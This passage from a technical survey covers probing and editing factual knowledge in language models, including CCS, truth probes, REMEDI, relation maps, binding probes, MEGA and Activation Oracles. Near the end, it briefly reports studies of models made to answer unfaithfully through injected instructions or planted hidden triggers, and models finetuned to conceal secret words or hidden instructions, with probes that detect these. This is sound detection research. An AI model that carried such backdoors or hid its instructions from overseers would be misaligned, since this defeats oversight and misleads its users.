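averaged over the questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could satisfy it by always answering 0.5, so the second term rewards a confident choice. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the loss at 0.01, so CCS can divide the answers into two groups without knowing which group is the true one. In the evaluation, Burns and colleagues took whichever assignment scored higher on the test set, which uses a small amount of label information.

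CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy on ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one answer. A linear probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. For GPT-J, the only purely left-to-right model of the six, CCS reached 61.7%, the model's corrected answers 56.0% and the labelled probe 78.1%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. These results give little evidence about stored facts, because eight of the ten datasets test sentiment, topic, inference between sentences or story endings.

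In the paper's own experiments, CCS sometimes worked best on middle layers and could work even when the model's outputs were uninformative. Burns and colleagues suggest that it may rely on different features from those that produce the output. If so, CCS is useful for catching a model that gives false answers, but less useful for finding out what produces an answer.

The main objection to CCS is that any property that flips between the two versions of a question can satisfy its loss, not just truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the versions, and CCS then tends to find the next most prominent one, which need not be knowledge. For example, if each prompt included a person's opinion, a probe that detected agreement with that person would satisfy the loss just as well.

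#### Transfer to new topics and settings

Labels make it easier to train a probe to detect truth, but the probe may still learn something that only coincides with truth in its training set. The usual test is to train it on one topic and use it on another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the truth directions that Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 with classifiers that use only the wording of each statement. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negated versions were tested on negated statements about Spanish words. They scored 0.96 on the Llama-2 model with 13 billion parameters and 0.99 on the one with 70 billion. The wording-only classifiers scored 0.50, which is chance. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than the wording.

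Probes trained on statements that one number is larger than another also transferred poorly to "smaller than" statements, scoring only 0.07 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 for the larger one. The probe that scored 0.07 was wrong almost every time, so it had found a real pattern, but one that predicted the opposite of the truth on the new statements. The wording-only classifier scored 0.00, presumably because the same numbers that make a "larger than" statement true make a "smaller than" statement false.

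The layer also affects whether a truth direction transfers to other kinds of statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUROC near zero in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked the false statements above the true ones. By the middle layers, the probes handled both kinds of statements.

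Poulis and colleagues explain the reversal by separating two directions, one for truth in general and one that points the opposite way when a sentence contains "not". At layer 7, the negation-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general one about 10%. The two explained similar amounts at layer 12, and the general direction dominated in later layers. A researcher who looked only at layer 7 could therefore report a seemingly excellent truth probe that fails on sentences containing "not". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had proposed that such failures depend more on the language model than on the probe. The layer results suggest that the choice of layer matters too.

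Probes transferred less well to harder statements. A probe trained on sentences that count how many of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on sentences about five cities. A probe trained directly on the five-city sentences reached 0.82, so the information was there, but in a different direction. Adding "Is the following correct?" before each statement also changed the directions. For simple factual statements, the new probes were almost at right angles to the old ones, and the old probes lost much of their accuracy at some layers. But probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to facts when the question was added.

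*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports a similar problem for answer probes in Qwen, Phi and Llama models. Most pairs of probes from different datasets had a cosine below 0.5, and probes transferred well only when their directions were similar. Calling the directions orthogonal may overstate the result. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B would typically have an absolute cosine of around 0.02. A cosine of 0.4 would be far above chance, even if one probe still couldn't work for both tasks. Poulis and colleagues also cite work in which training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer, so narrow training data may be part of the problem.

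### Knowledge that the model doesn't express

Probes have also become a way to look for facts that a model holds but doesn't put into words. Calderon and colleagues inferred such facts from answers alone. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compare what a model's outputs reveal with what its hidden states reveal, using the same measure for both. For a question $q$, they pair every correct answer $a$ with every plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$. A scoring function $S$ gives each answer a number, and the model's knowledge relative to that function is the share of pairs in the right order:

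$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

An external function may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal function may also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every external one.

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing and had another language model grade them all. They used three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. The internal score came from a linear answer probe.

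One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Two of the answers were correct and four were wrong, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Gemma's generation probability ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, asking Gemma to check each answer did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

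The probe beat the best external score for every combination of model and relation. The relative gap averaged 40%, but was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of questions, the model produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the missing correct answers to the list raised accuracy to 32.0%.

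#### What the answer probe needs

The probe needs a carefully selected training set. Gekhman and colleagues used 2,000 questions, 500 for each relation, that did not overlap with the test questions, although half as many worked nearly as well. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. If they had invented the wrong answers, the probe might have learned which answers the model is likely to produce. If they had used wrong answers to questions the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to detect unfamiliar questions. They did not test whether either problem would have occurred. They used a separate set of about 200 questions to choose the best layer.

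The comparison is somewhat uneven because the probe was trained on labelled questions about the same four relations, while the external scores had no training. The study excluded questions that contained the full reference answer, but the bus example shows that a clue can remain. A rule that prefers any answer sharing a word with the question would also have ordered all eight pairs correctly. Such clues are presumably rarer for authors and record labels, where the probe still did better, so they probably don't explain the whole gap. A random-model control like that of Zhong and colleagues would show how much the probe can learn without the model's knowledge.

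*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, whose training text is public, with multiple-choice questions about facts that appeared in that text exactly once. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 53.64% correctly, while a linear probe separated correct from incorrect answers with a score of 84.29%. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 68.23% correctly, and its probe score was the same. Ye and colleagues warn that accuracy and probe scores aren't directly comparable, so the gap between them doesn't measure hidden knowledge.

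Comparing probe scores with each other is safer. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the score was 78.29% on web facts from the training text, but about 51% on events after the model's release. This gap would be expected if the probe reads stored facts. But with five worked examples in the prompt, the score on recent events rose to 70.25%, so the probe could apparently use something other than a stored fact. Ye and colleagues had also removed every recent question that any of the models answered correctly in repeated attempts, which makes the remaining set unusual.

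### Probes against the requirements

To find where a model places the Eiffel Tower, a user could train an attribute probe on other landmarks. The user would not have to supply "Paris" as a candidate, but the probe could return "Paris" only if that label was in its training data. Each new relation needs new labelled examples, so attribute probes fail requirement 1, that a tool accept any fact in ordinary language. They meet requirement 2, reading without a list of candidates, only for relations with a known and fairly small set of values.

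Truth probes accept ordinary sentences and may not need retraining for simple statements on a new topic. But the user has to supply Paris as a possible answer before the probe can score "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". A program could try every large city, but that wouldn't work for finding out who someone is married to, because there are billions of possible answers.

Gekhman and colleagues partly avoid this by having the model generate the candidate answers. But for 56% of their questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The probe could find the correct answer in some of these cases only because the researchers already knew it and added it to the candidates. A user who didn't know it would get whichever wrong answer the probe scored highest, even though reading the hidden states would have been most useful in these cases.

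Hidden knowledge is also a problem for requirement 3. If the probe ranks the right answer first and the model almost never produces it, then whatever the probe reads isn't controlling what the model generates. The reading may still correctly describe what the model holds, but it can't be used to predict the model's answer or, without an intervention, to explain it.

Truth probes can respond to both stored facts and facts in the context, but they don't distinguish between the two, as requirement 6 asks. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2025 result that placing a premise before a statement can shift a probe's output for that statement. A news item about the tower's move to Rome might therefore change the output, and the user would have to run the probe with and without the item to find out whether the output came from a stored fact or the context.

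A probe doesn't change the model, so the requirements about editing apply only when it is part of another method. REMEDI's learned vectors can serve as both probes and edits, and researchers have used truth probes to check whether training on false documents gave a model a new belief. This check is reliable only if the probe still works on the changed model. If the training also moved the truth direction, a probe fitted beforehand could misclassify the claim about Rome, and fitting a new one would require statements that the researcher can still label with confidence.

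## Fact encodings that both read and write

A model may not use the information that a probe finds, so Hernandez and colleagues trained REMEDI on the model's output instead of on labels. REMEDI turns an attribute into a vector and adds it to a subject's hidden state. Training adjusts how it makes the vector until the model's next words fit the attribute. The same vector can also work as a probe, because comparing it with an unedited hidden state gives a score for how strongly that state already carries the attribute.

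REMEDI takes its way of stating facts from the probe in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021). That paper wrote claims about a described situation, such as what a particular beaker holds, as plain sentences and encoded them with the language model itself. The probe compared each encoded sentence with the hidden states of the words about that beaker and picked the best match among all the possible contents. A sentence can describe any attribute, so a method built this way doesn't need a separate output for each label.

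### How REMEDI builds an encoding

Suppose a user wants GPT-J to treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome. REMEDI runs the model on the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is located in Rome" and averages the hidden states of the tokens after the subject. The average is $h_{\text{attr}}$. A learned matrix $W$ and a learned vector $b$ turn it into a fact encoding, which REMEDI adds to the hidden state of the subject's last token at one layer:

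$$z = h_{\text{entity}} + W h_{\text{attr}} + b$$

The later layers then compute from $z$. $W$ and $b$ are the same for every fact in a dataset, so a new fact requires only one run of the model on a sentence and no further training.

Each training example has four parts: a prompt, the position of the subject in it, an attribute and a target word or phrase. In one example the prompt is "John went to work at", the attribute is "plays the oboe" and the target is "the concert hall". The language model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise

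$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{tgt}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

where, with every probability $p_z$ taken after the edit,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tgt}} = -\log p_z(t_{\text{tgt}}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} = \log p_z(t_{\text{prior}}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_z(\cdot \mid x_{<i}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big)$$

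The first term is small when the model gives the target a high probability. Without it, training could settle on a vector that matches the attribute but has no effect on the output. The second term lowers the probability of $t_{\text{prior}}$, the answer the model would have given before the edit, so that "Paris" doesn't remain likely alongside "Rome". The third term uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to penalise changes in the model's predictions at the words between the subject and the end of the prompt. Without it, training could produce an editor that makes the model predict "Rome" everywhere. Hernandez and colleagues set $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$ for CounterFact. They left out the second term for people and concepts, where the edit has no single old answer to remove.

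To read a fact, REMEDI computes the encoding as before but doesn't add it to anything:

$$d_{\text{attr}} = W h_{\text{attr}} + b$$

An attribute's score is the dot product $h_{\text{entity}} \cdot d_{\text{attr}}$. The user also supplies a false attribute, called a distractor. If the distractor scores higher than the true attribute, REMEDI predicts that the model will answer wrongly.

A two-dimensional example shows both uses. Let the tower's hidden state be $h = (1, 0)$, with $d_{\text{Paris}} = (2, 0)$ and $d_{\text{Rome}} = (-1, 2)$. The Paris score is $1 \times 2 + 0 \times 0 = 2$ and the Rome score is $-1$, so REMEDI reads Paris. Adding $d_{\text{Rome}}$ to $h$ gives $z = (0, 2)$, which changes the Paris score to 0 and the Rome score to 4.

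With $d_{\text{Rome}} = (0, 2)$ instead, the edited state would be $(1, 2)$. The Rome score would again be 4, but the Paris score would stay at 2 because $d_{\text{Rome}}$ is at right angles to $d_{\text{Paris}}$. The second loss term discourages edits like this, which add Rome without removing Paris, although it acts on the model's answers and not on the scores.

The example also shows why reading a fact back can't confirm that an edit worked. Adding a vector $d$ to a hidden state always raises the score for $d$ by $\|d\|^2$, here from $-1$ to 4, even if the later layers don't use the change. Only the model's output can show whether the edit had an effect.

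### Occupations and false facts

The first test covered failures to use context, like GPT-J's mistake about Anita's job. Hernandez and colleagues computed $h_{\text{attr}}$ from the person's biographical sentence, so REMEDI had no information about the person that the prompt lacked. They added the encoding to the person's name at layer 12. With the biography in the prompt, the share of people whose true occupation GPT-J ranked first rose from 55% to 71%. Without the biography, it rose from 5% to 66%, which is higher than the 55% GPT-J reached with the biography and no edit. The editor was trained only on names without biographies, so the improvement with biographies shows that its effect carried over to prompts with more text.

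The comparison favours REMEDI in one respect, because $W$ and $b$ were fitted to 5,000 biographies with known occupations and the unedited model was not. The map they define may have learned which sentences go with which jobs. If so, the edit partly inserts a trained classifier's answer instead of helping GPT-J use what it had read. Training an ordinary classifier on the same averaged hidden states would show how much of the gain comes from this.

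These results also come from models that are now old. On Llama-2-13B, released in 2023, the edit raised accuracy from 71% to 72% with the biography and from 4% to 64% without it. So REMEDI could still insert an occupation, but it added little when the model already had the biography. On the smaller GPT-2 XL, accuracy rose from 7.9% to 8.4% with the biography and from 1% to 27% without it.

The second test overwrote stored facts from CounterFact by editing at layer 1. Efficacy here is the share of cases where the new object becomes more probable than the old one. The neighbourhood score is the share of answers about similar subjects that stay the same. Consistency compares the wording of generated text with Wikipedia articles about other subjects that really have the new attribute. Essence compares the model's continuations of "The Eiffel Tower is" from before and after the edit, to check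 whether it still describes a tower. The comparison methods include ROME, the weight editor of Meng and colleagues.

| Method on GPT-J | Efficacy | Neighbourhood | Consistency | Essence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact stated in the prompt | 80.2 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 40.5 |
| Subject replaced by one with the attribute | 79.9 | 100.0 | 33.0 | 7.5 |
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100.0 | 33.6 | 24.8 |
| Finetuning | 100.0 | 10.6 | 23.5 | 28.6 |
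| ROME | 100.0 | 79.1 | 43.0 | 27.0 |

REMEDI gets a perfect neighbourhood score because it changes the hidden state of the named subject during one run, so a prompt about the Arc de Triomphe runs on the original model. The two methods that change only the prompt also score 100 for the same reason. ROME changes weights that other subjects also use, and about 21% of the answers about neighbours changed. The score therefore reflects the type of edit more than the precision of REMEDI's vectors.

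The second row, which Hernandez and colleagues intended as a realistic upper bound for consistency and fluency, also helps to interpret efficacy. In this row the model is writing ordinary text about a subject that has the attribute, but the target object was more probable than the old one in only 79.9% of cases, against 98.2% for REMEDI and 100% for ROME. An edited model can thus favour the new attribute more strongly than it would for a subject that really has it. A user who wanted the Eiffel Tower to be like any other Roman landmark might think such an edit goes too far.

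REMEDI also works for attributes absent from its training set. About two thirds of the test facts used an attribute from the training set, and efficacy was 99.5% for these and 95.5% for the rest. This is some evidence that $W$ is a general translation from phrases to encodings rather than a store of memorised encodings, at least for the kinds of facts in CounterFact.

### What changes along with an attribute

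The text GPT-J wrote after edits reflects the lower essence score. When Hernandez and colleagues changed Leonhard Euler's field to opera, the model described a composer born in Venice. The birthplace fits the new profession, but the edit didn't specify it. Other edits did more damage. When Wiener schnitzel was given the attribute "from Japan", the model described it as an anime series, and after an edit about London's twin city, it said that London is in Munich.

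To study these side effects, the researchers edited common nouns, using a dataset in which people had listed typical features of 541 concepts, such as that olives are green. Each edit gave a concept a feature it lacks, such as that olives are made of metal. The researchers then measured the probability of features that tend to go with the new one (such as being shiny), the concept's original features, and random features.

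Features related to the new one became more probable by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 0.4 points when the prompt stated that olives are made of metal. Random features rose by 0.2 points. The original features changed by 0.5 points on average, but the changes varied widely because some of these features, like being edible, conflict with the edit. The correlation between the model's probabilities and human judgements rose from 0.11 to 0.29 for the related features and fell from 0.26 to 0.19 for the original ones.

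This result can't separate what GPT-J infers about metal objects from what $W$ learned about features that go together. Hernandez and colleagues trained the editor on pairs of features that occur together, with one as the attribute and the other as the target, so it practised raising "shiny" when given "made of metal", or similar pairs. The test pairs were new, so the editor didn't just memorise them, but $W$ could still have learned more generally which features go together.

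The size of the vectors may explain some of the damage. For CounterFact and the concepts, the added vector was much larger than the hidden state it changed, and the edited state was sometimes more than twice as large as the original. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that an edited state may need to be large to attract attention from later layers. They also note that hidden states vary so much in size across different kinds of text that the edited ones may not be unusual for the model.

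### Predicting errors from the encodings

As a probe, REMEDI was used to predict when unedited GPT-J would give a wrong answer. For stored facts, the true fact was the attribute and CounterFact's false fact was the distractor. For context facts, the prompt stated something new, such as that London Bridge is in Arizona, and the model made an error if it still rated London more likely. The probe used the encodings trained for editing and hidden states from whichever layer worked best.

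Hernandez and colleagues report two measures. $F_1$ combines the share of predicted errors that are real with the share of real errors that the method finds. The other is the phi coefficient, a correlation between predictions and outcomes,

$$\phi = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

where $TP$ and $FP$ count right and wrong predictions of an error, and $TN$ and $FN$ count right and wrong predictions of a correct answer. Perfect prediction gives 1 and guessing gives about 0.

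| Method | $F_1$, stored facts | $\phi$, stored facts | $F_1$, context facts | $\phi$, context facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true facts | .33 | .21 | .38 | .18 |
| Probe trained on the model's own answers | .53 | .43 | .40 | .21 |
| REMEDI | .39 | .26 | .42 | .24 |
| REMEDI on a random network | .54 | .09 | .51 | .04 |
| Classifier trained on labelled errors | .94 | .93 | .94 | .93 |

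The random network, which contains no facts, has a higher $F_1$ than every method except the classifier trained on labelled errors. $F_1$ does not count correct answers that a method recognises as correct, and it depends heavily on how common errors are. If half of a model's answers are wrong, as one might expect of a random network choosing between two objects, flipping a coin gives an $F_1$ of 0.50. GPT-J preferred the false object for 816 of 5,000 facts, and at that rate flipping a coin gives only 0.25. Coin flipping has a $\phi$ of zero in both cases, so $\phi$ is the better measure here.

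By that measure, REMEDI detects something, but not much. Its advantage over the other probes on context facts is small, and a probe trained on the model's own answers did considerably better on stored facts. The classifier that scored .93 was trained on answers already marked right or wrong and doesn't identify which fact is at fault, so it isn't a direct alternative to REMEDI, though it does show that the errors are predictable. Hernandez and colleagues write that the method carries over to context facts in all the models they tested, but the results for the other two models give little support for this, with $\phi$ on context facts at .01 for GPT-2 XL and .07 for Llama-2-13B.

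Even this modest result required training examples, a known attribute and a distractor, and it came from simple prompts.

### Maps for a whole relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found a way to read some facts without a candidate answer. They consider what the model computes between two points: the hidden state $s$ of the subject in a middle layer, and the final hidden state $o$ from which the model predicts the object. For a relation such as "plays the instrument", they approximate this computation by

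$$o \approx \beta W_r s + b_r$$

The matrix $W_r$ is an average of the model's slopes over eight examples of the relation. For one example, such as Miles Davis and the trumpet, the slopes measure how much each number in $o$ would change if each number in $s$ changed slightly. The averaged slopes underestimate the size of the change, and the constant $\beta$ corrects for this. To read a fact about a new subject, the researchers apply the map to the subject's hidden state and convert the result into words with the model's usual last step, so the answer can be any token in the vocabulary.

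The researchers tested 47 relations on GPT-J and counted how often the map's top word matched the model's. They compared only the object's first token and used only facts that the model gets right. The match was above 60% for almost half of the relations, but the map failed for others. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched more than 6% of these answers at any layer. Relations whose objects are names of people or companies did worst, possibly because there are too many such names for one layer to encode in this form.

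Running the map backwards gives an edit. To make Miles Davis a guitarist, one takes the final state $o'$ that the model computes for a guitarist such as Cat Stevens and changes the subject's hidden state by

$$\Delta s = W_r^{-1}(o' - o)$$

A direct inverse can be unstable. If $W_r$ shrinks some direction to a hundredth of its length, the inverse magnifies the corresponding difference in the output a hundredfold, even if that difference is only noise. The researchers therefore use an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions. For nearly all relations, these edits succeeded more often than the map predicted answers correctly. Relations with more accurate maps also tended to be easier to edit, with a correlation of 0.84. These results are better evidence than a probe's accuracy that the map describes something the model uses.

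The same map can reveal a stored fact even when the prompt contradicts it. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues wrote prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and had GPT-J complete the sentence a third time. Across 11,891 such prompts, the model's top word was the true answer only 2% of the time. The map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%. The model presumably copied the false answer from the prompt while the subject's hidden state still encoded the true one. The disagreement between the map and the output is useful here because it shows which fact came from training and which from the prompt.

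Unlike REMEDI, the map doesn't need candidate answers, but it limits what a user can ask. Each relation needs its own examples and map, while REMEDI accepts any attribute phrase of the kind it was trained on. The map also can't cover relations that the model decodes in a more complicated way.

### Who has which attribute

Text often describes several people at once. After "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the hidden states contain two names and two jobs, and a probe can detect all four without identifying who has which job. REMEDI could compare Greg's hidden state with an encoding of each job, but only if the user lists the jobs.

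To answer questions about the text, a model must connect each attribute to its owner. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposes that the model gives both the same abstract tag, or binding ID. Greg and "nurse" carry one tag, while Laura and "physicist" carry another. When a question mentions Greg, the model looks for the attribute with his tag. One supporting experiment swaps the hidden states of the two attributes. The model still pairs each with its original owner, which means it looks up attributes by tag rather than by position in the text.

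In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) used this idea to read out whole statements. Simple probes first detect names and jobs at individual tokens. The method then compares the tokens within a binding subspace, a small set of directions in which the hidden states of a name and its own attribute are similar. Suppose Greg has coordinates $(1, 0)$ in this subspace, "nurse" has $(0.9, 0.1)$ and "physicist" has $(0.1, 0.9)$. Greg's dot product is 0.9 with "nurse" and 0.1 with "physicist", so the method outputs WorksAs(Greg, nurse). The probes were trained on simple English templates but also worked on short stories and Spanish translations.

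The user doesn't have to propose a statement. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), building statements from separately detected parts makes probing more open-ended. A few probes for parts such as names and countries can produce many combinations. But the parts still come from fixed lists, and the 2024 version of *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* describes its test as a closed world with finitely many predicates and properties.

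Feng and colleagues also tested prompts that made the models answer unfaithfully, through injected instructions, hidden triggers planted in training, or gender bias. The probes' statements still matched the text when the answers did not. In Anita's case, this would mean that the model had connected her to the law but failed to use the connection. REMEDI's error detector instead assumes that a model goes wrong when the right attribute is missing or weak in the subject's hidden state. Both kinds of failure could occur, and the first would help explain why the detector misses so many errors.

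Later work suggests that binding is more complicated than a single tag. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studies texts in which each person has several attributes, such as a birthplace and a current home. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, an attribute's hidden state encodes an index for its entity and an index for its relation, both numbered in order of mention. Using a few directions from a middle layer, the researchers could plot the attributes as a grid with one cell for each combination of entity and relation.

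They then tested whether the model uses the grid. The prompt said where Sean and Jose were born and where they now live, then gave Sean's current city as an example and asked for Jose's. Shifting the example's hidden state by one step along the relation direction made the original answer less likely and the answer from the next relation more likely. Disturbing the attributes' hidden states along the grid's directions lowered accuracy sharply, but disturbing them along random directions had little effect. Shifting along the relation direction edits context facts in a way REMEDI can't, by changing which of the cities in the text the model retrieves rather than inserting a new one.

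These texts are artificial and orderly, and such readings may not extend to longer ones. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that the signal for an item's position is reliable near the beginning and end of the context but blurred in the middle, where the models rely more on two other mechanisms with sharper signals. Facts that change within a text are another difficulty. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-70B as it processed descriptions of objects in several boxes and operations on them. The last token's hidden state did not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes, so a tool that reads only that state could miss facts that the model can still work out from earlier tokens.

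### Run-time edits and permanent edits

Edits made with REMEDI or the relation maps last for only one run, so a user can make the model place the tower in Rome in one conversation and leave it in Paris in the next. To undo an edit, the user simply doesn't apply it again. A permanent edit like ROME's stays in every copy of the edited model and needs no extra program, but users can't choose when it applies.

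Something outside the model has to decide when to apply a run-time edit. In the CounterFact tests, the researchers knew which subject each prompt was about and where its name ended. A deployed tool would have to work this out for every prompt, and a perfect neighbourhood score doesn't show that it could. It would need to recognise that "la tour Eiffel" and "the iron tower on the Champ de Mars" both refer to the Eiffel Tower. It would also need to handle a question about the sights of Paris, which never names the tower but has a different answer after the edit.

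*The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) includes the decision in its method, MEGA. The researchers first compared models before and after successful edits made with four existing methods, and calculated how much each layer's attention and MLP blocks raised or lowered the probability of the old and new answers. Attention in the middle and late layers did the most to promote the new answer, while attention and MLPs together suppressed the old one.

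MEGA produces a similar shift without changing the weights. For each fact, it collects hidden states at the last token of two sets of prompts, one for the old behaviour and one for the new. It reduces the states to 512 dimensions and fits a map $m(h) = Ah + b$ that moves the old-behaviour states onto the new-behaviour ones. A scope detector measures each new prompt's distance from the edited fact. If the prompt is close enough, MEGA applies the map over a range of layers, and otherwise the model runs unchanged.

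Cao and colleagues tested MEGA on 120 edits from CounterFact and 120 from Popular, a set of edits about well-known entities with questions about related facts. All figures are success rates.

| Test | ROME, GPT-2 XL | MEGA, GPT-2 XL | ROME, Llama-2-7B | MEGA, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact: direct question | 1.00 | .99 | 1.00 | .99 |
| CounterFact: other wordings | .80 | .93 | .81 | .91 |
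| CounterFact: unrelated facts kept | .86 | .87 | .91 | .89 |
| CounterFact: prompt disputes the new answer | .36 | 1.00 | .03 | 1.00 |
| Popular: direct question | .96 | .80 | .99 | .82 |
| Popular: other names for the subject | .53 | .64 | .73 | .64 |
| Popular: subject described indirectly | .00 | .45 | .04 | .25 |
| Popular: other facts about the subject kept | .27 | .32 | .53 | .33 |

MEGA was clearly better on reworded prompts in CounterFact and on questions that described the subject indirectly. For example, after an edit to Prince's sibling, it was tested on a question about the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records. On Popular, it was worse at the direct question and kept only about a third of the other facts about the subject. Its average over all the Popular measures was higher than ROME's on GPT-2 XL (.50 against .40) but lower on Llama-2-7B (.42 against .50).

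The largest gain is on prompts that reject the new answer and ask the model to reconsider. An edit is of little use if any objection can reverse it, but such a prompt might also contain information the model needs. If a user wrote that the tower had since moved back to Paris, an edit this firm might keep the model from using that new fact. Cao and colleagues did not test that case.

The layer analysis seems to matter less than the title suggests. On CounterFact with GPT-2 XL, steering layers 15 to 40, the range best supported by the analysis, gave the same average score as steering layers 31 to 47, .958. An earlier method that steers only the last layer reached .93. Steering the early layers, or only the MLP outputs, worked badly, so the analysis does help rule out some parts of the model.

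The scope detector probably causes most of the damage to unrelated facts. On Llama-2-7B, every variant of MEGA preserved 88.8% of these facts on CounterFact, even the variants that steered only the MLPs and almost never produced the new answer. The simplest explanation is that the detector misclassified about one in nine unrelated prompts as questions about the edited fact. The tests made only one edit at a time. With thousands of edits, the detector would also have to select the right map for each prompt.

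## Turning hidden states into text

Probes and REMEDI can find only what the user specifies, and the relation maps of Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues work only for a relation the user has picked. If a model had stored a false story about why the Eiffel Tower was built, none of these methods would reveal it unless someone already suspected it. Other methods turn a hidden state into words, so the user doesn't have to guess what it contains.

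The simplest is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist described in 2020. It takes a hidden state $h$ from a middle layer, skips the remaining layers and applies the model's last step, much as Geva and colleagues did for "Iron Man":

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h))$$

Here norm rescales the vector, the matrix $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens needs no training, but it assumes that the middle layers encode words the same way the last layer does, and this assumption becomes less accurate in earlier layers. It also returns only a ranked list of tokens, so "Paris" near the top could mean that the model encodes the tower's location, or only that it is about to output the word.

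Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a model to describe its own hidden state in text. The user takes a hidden state from one run and inserts it at a placeholder in a second prompt, such as one that asks for a description of "x". The model then continues the second prompt as if the placeholder stood for whatever the hidden state encodes. The output can be a whole sentence, and this method needs no training either. But the model wasn't trained to process a middle-layer vector in place of a word, so the results can depend heavily on how the user sets up the prompt.

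### Activation Oracles

An Activation Oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about hidden states. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) builds on LatentQA, a 2024 method that trained such a model on one narrow kind of question. It widens the training to test whether the model learns to answer other kinds too. The oracle is a finetuned copy of the model whose hidden states it reads.

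To find out where a model places the tower, a user would run the model on a text about the tower and save the hidden states of some of its tokens. The prompt for the oracle contains the number of the layer they came from, a placeholder token for each saved state, and a question such as "Which city is this landmark in?" Near the start of the oracle's computation, the method adds each saved state $v$ to the oracle's own hidden state $h$ at the matching placeholder:

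$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

This keeps the direction of $v$ but gives it the same length as $h$. If $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $v = (0, 10)$, the method adds $(0, 5)$ to $h$ and gets $(3, 9)$. Karvonen and colleagues add the vector rather than replace $h$ with it because replacement made the hidden states grow too large during training.

The training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about the system prompt, the text that tells a chat model how to behave. Others were yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the saved ones, a task that can use any text and needs no labels. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

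One test used 20 Gemma models, each finetuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another test, a Llama model followed hidden instructions that it would not reveal. The oracle identified them in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. In two of three tests like these, the oracle matched or beat the best method that only prompts the model.

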